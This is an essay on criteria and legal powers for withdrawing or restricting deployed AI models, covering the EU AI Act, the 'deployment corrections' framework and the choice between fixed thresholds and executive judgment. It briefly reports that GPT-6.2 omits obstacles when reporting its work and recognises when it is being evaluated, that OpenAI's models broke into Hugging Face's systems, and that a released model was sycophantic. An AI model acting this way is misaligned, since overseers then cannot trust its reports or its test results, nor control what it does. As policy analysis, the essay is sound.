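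OpenAI released GPT-6.1's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, which makes the bar even harder to identify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces OpenAI's summary, in which the new model and a smaller one score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but are "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been clearly better than the canceled model, or OpenAI may have weighed the fault differently this time, but outsiders can't tell which without a published score.

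Still, the decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, on the eve of its developer conference, and Jackson mentions users who promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson gives OpenAI credit but says that relying on any private company for such decisions is "negligent and naive", given the money to be made from having the best model. In *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), the AI researcher Kate Devlin similarly observes that companies, not regulators, still make these decisions.

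### What the EU can order in December 2026

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities some of the power that Jackson and Devlin want for them. Under the Act's definitions, a recall affects systems already in use, but a withdrawal does not. Lawmakers amended the timetable in 2026, so only some of the relevant provisions apply so far.

| Provision | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Makers of high-risk systems must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Not yet: December 2027 for most, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
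| National authorities may order a system's correction, withdrawal or recall | Applies since August 2026 |
| The Commission may ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | Applies since August 2026 |
| Ban on AI for nudification and child sexual abuse material | Applies since December 2 |

The first duty would be the closest thing European law has to a criterion for withdrawal. A maker that has reason to believe its system does not meet the Act's requirements must act at once, without waiting for an authority. But the duty applies to high-risk systems, which are mainly those used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it insults people or invents scientific papers.

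National authorities can examine any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including privacy. If they find a breach of the Act, they set a deadline for correcting, withdrawing or recalling the system, normally no more than 15 working days. That is quick for a public authority but much slower than the 16 hours Microsoft took to switch off Tay. The need to find a breach is a bigger obstacle, because the Act has no general rule against racist or false answers. It does require companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to label many kinds of artificial content. A new Tay that disclosed that it was a bot would probably comply, but a new version of Grok's undressing tool would violate the nudification ban.

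The Commission's powers concern general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For the most powerful models, the Act uses the term "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broader than the developers' lists of catastrophes. Widespread privacy violations might qualify, but a few offensive replies would not.

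The Act leaves the Commission to judge what to measure and where to set the threshold. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 goes a little further by having developers who sign its safety chapter decide for themselves, in advance, which systemic risks they will accept. They also promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when the risks exceed that level. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

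### Deployment corrections

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their 2023 proposal for the period after release, when most safety frameworks offer little help. "Deployment corrections" is their name for restrictions on a model already in use. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins that their defenses fail to prevent. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages, which Pip can illustrate:

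1. Preparation. Halden writes its thresholds, names the people who may act on them, and checks that it can turn off pictures in the API as well as on the website.
2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff follow the logs and users' complaints, and work out whether the degrading pictures come from one abusive account or from a fault that anyone can trigger.
3. Execution. The engineer on duty turns off the pictures, and Halden tells the travel firms that have built Pip into their own software.
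4. Recovery and follow-up. Halden repairs the fault, tests the repair, decides whether pictures should return, and finds out why it missed the problem before launch.

Two earlier cases show why the stages belong together. In July 2025, xAI's staff noticed Grok's bad replies hours before they turned off its public answers, so monitoring worked at least in part, but execution was slow. Microsoft switched Tay off within a day but then put it back online by accident.

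O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over who can reach a model, set up a team for such emergencies, and tell business customers beforehand that they may restrict access. The last recommendation addresses the risk that a travel firm with a contract for uninterrupted service will threaten to sue if Halden turns Pip off, which could make Halden hesitate when it needs to act. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) endorses the scheme and stresses that it depends on preset thresholds and continuous logging, without which a company cannot tell whether its model's output has crossed a threshold.

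The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website. It was introduced in July 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the startup Hugging Face. Nearly all companies that run their own services already have this ability. They have lacked a rule for using it, and the bill, as described in that report, does not appear to supply one.

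The 2023 proposal focuses on catastrophic risks and gives no figures for ordinary harms, though its four stages would work just as well for racist tweets. It calls for developers, standards bodies and regulators to agree on a common approach, because a company that acts alone may lose customers to its rivals. It also discusses the computing power that models run on as another possible point of intervention.

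### Fixed thresholds or executive judgment

The main argument for a fixed threshold is that people choose it before they have a reason to ignore the harm. When a product fails, executives know what a shutdown will cost but can only guess at the harm, and their guesses differ. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). Both may have been right about their own models, but neither decision shows outsiders what would have led the company to decide differently.

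Developers can game thresholds, though, by rerunning a test under different conditions until the result looks good, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra were "the maximum at any effort", and two Stanford researchers complained that the system card did not always properly explain how OpenAI had done the tests. Those were scores the company was advertising, but a developer could meet a safety threshold the same way. A model that behaves better under test than in use can also pass a threshold based on tests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being evaluated. Counting real failures after release avoids this problem, but a company can still lower the count by narrowing its definition of "severe".

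Outsiders can also trigger a threshold on purpose. If Microsoft had announced that ten severe tweets would end Tay, 4chan users could have typed "repeat after me" ten times and shut it down within a minute. That might have been a good result for Tay, but a similar rule would let any organized group shut down a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. A company can reduce this risk by counting how many unconnected users encountered the fault, and by pausing one feature before it considers withdrawing the whole service.

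False alarms can trigger a withdrawal rule before real failures do. Suppose a filter watching Tay caught half of the severe tweets and wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless ones. It would raise about one false alarm a minute and one correct alarm every 20 minutes. A rule that switched Tay off after ten alarms would do so in about ten minutes, usually with nothing severe among the ten. If the rule required ten alarms confirmed by a person, it would take more than three hours but would act on real failures. One reviewer could keep up with the alarms. Whether the delay is worth it depends on what the rule switches off, since an unnecessary hour-long shutdown does little damage if it affects only image generation but may disrupt thousands of businesses if it affects an entire chatbot.

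The best argument for relying on judgment is that rules written in advance can miss failures nobody foresaw. Google could have written a hundred thresholds for Gemini in January 2024 without including one for images of female popes. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update in 2025, its measurements looked good, but the people who thought the model felt slightly off were right. Under a strict rule based only on those measurements, OpenAI would still have gone ahead with the release.

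This argument supports letting people stop a product sooner than the rules require, but not letting them keep it running after it has crossed a threshold. A company could let any senior member of its safety team pause a feature for a day on suspicion alone. Crossing a threshold would pause the feature automatically, and turning it back on would require a written reason and the agreement of someone whose bonus did not depend on the feature. O'Brien and colleagues' mix of automatic and human triggers allows for this arrangement, and a company could adopt it for racist or false answers without waiting for a law.
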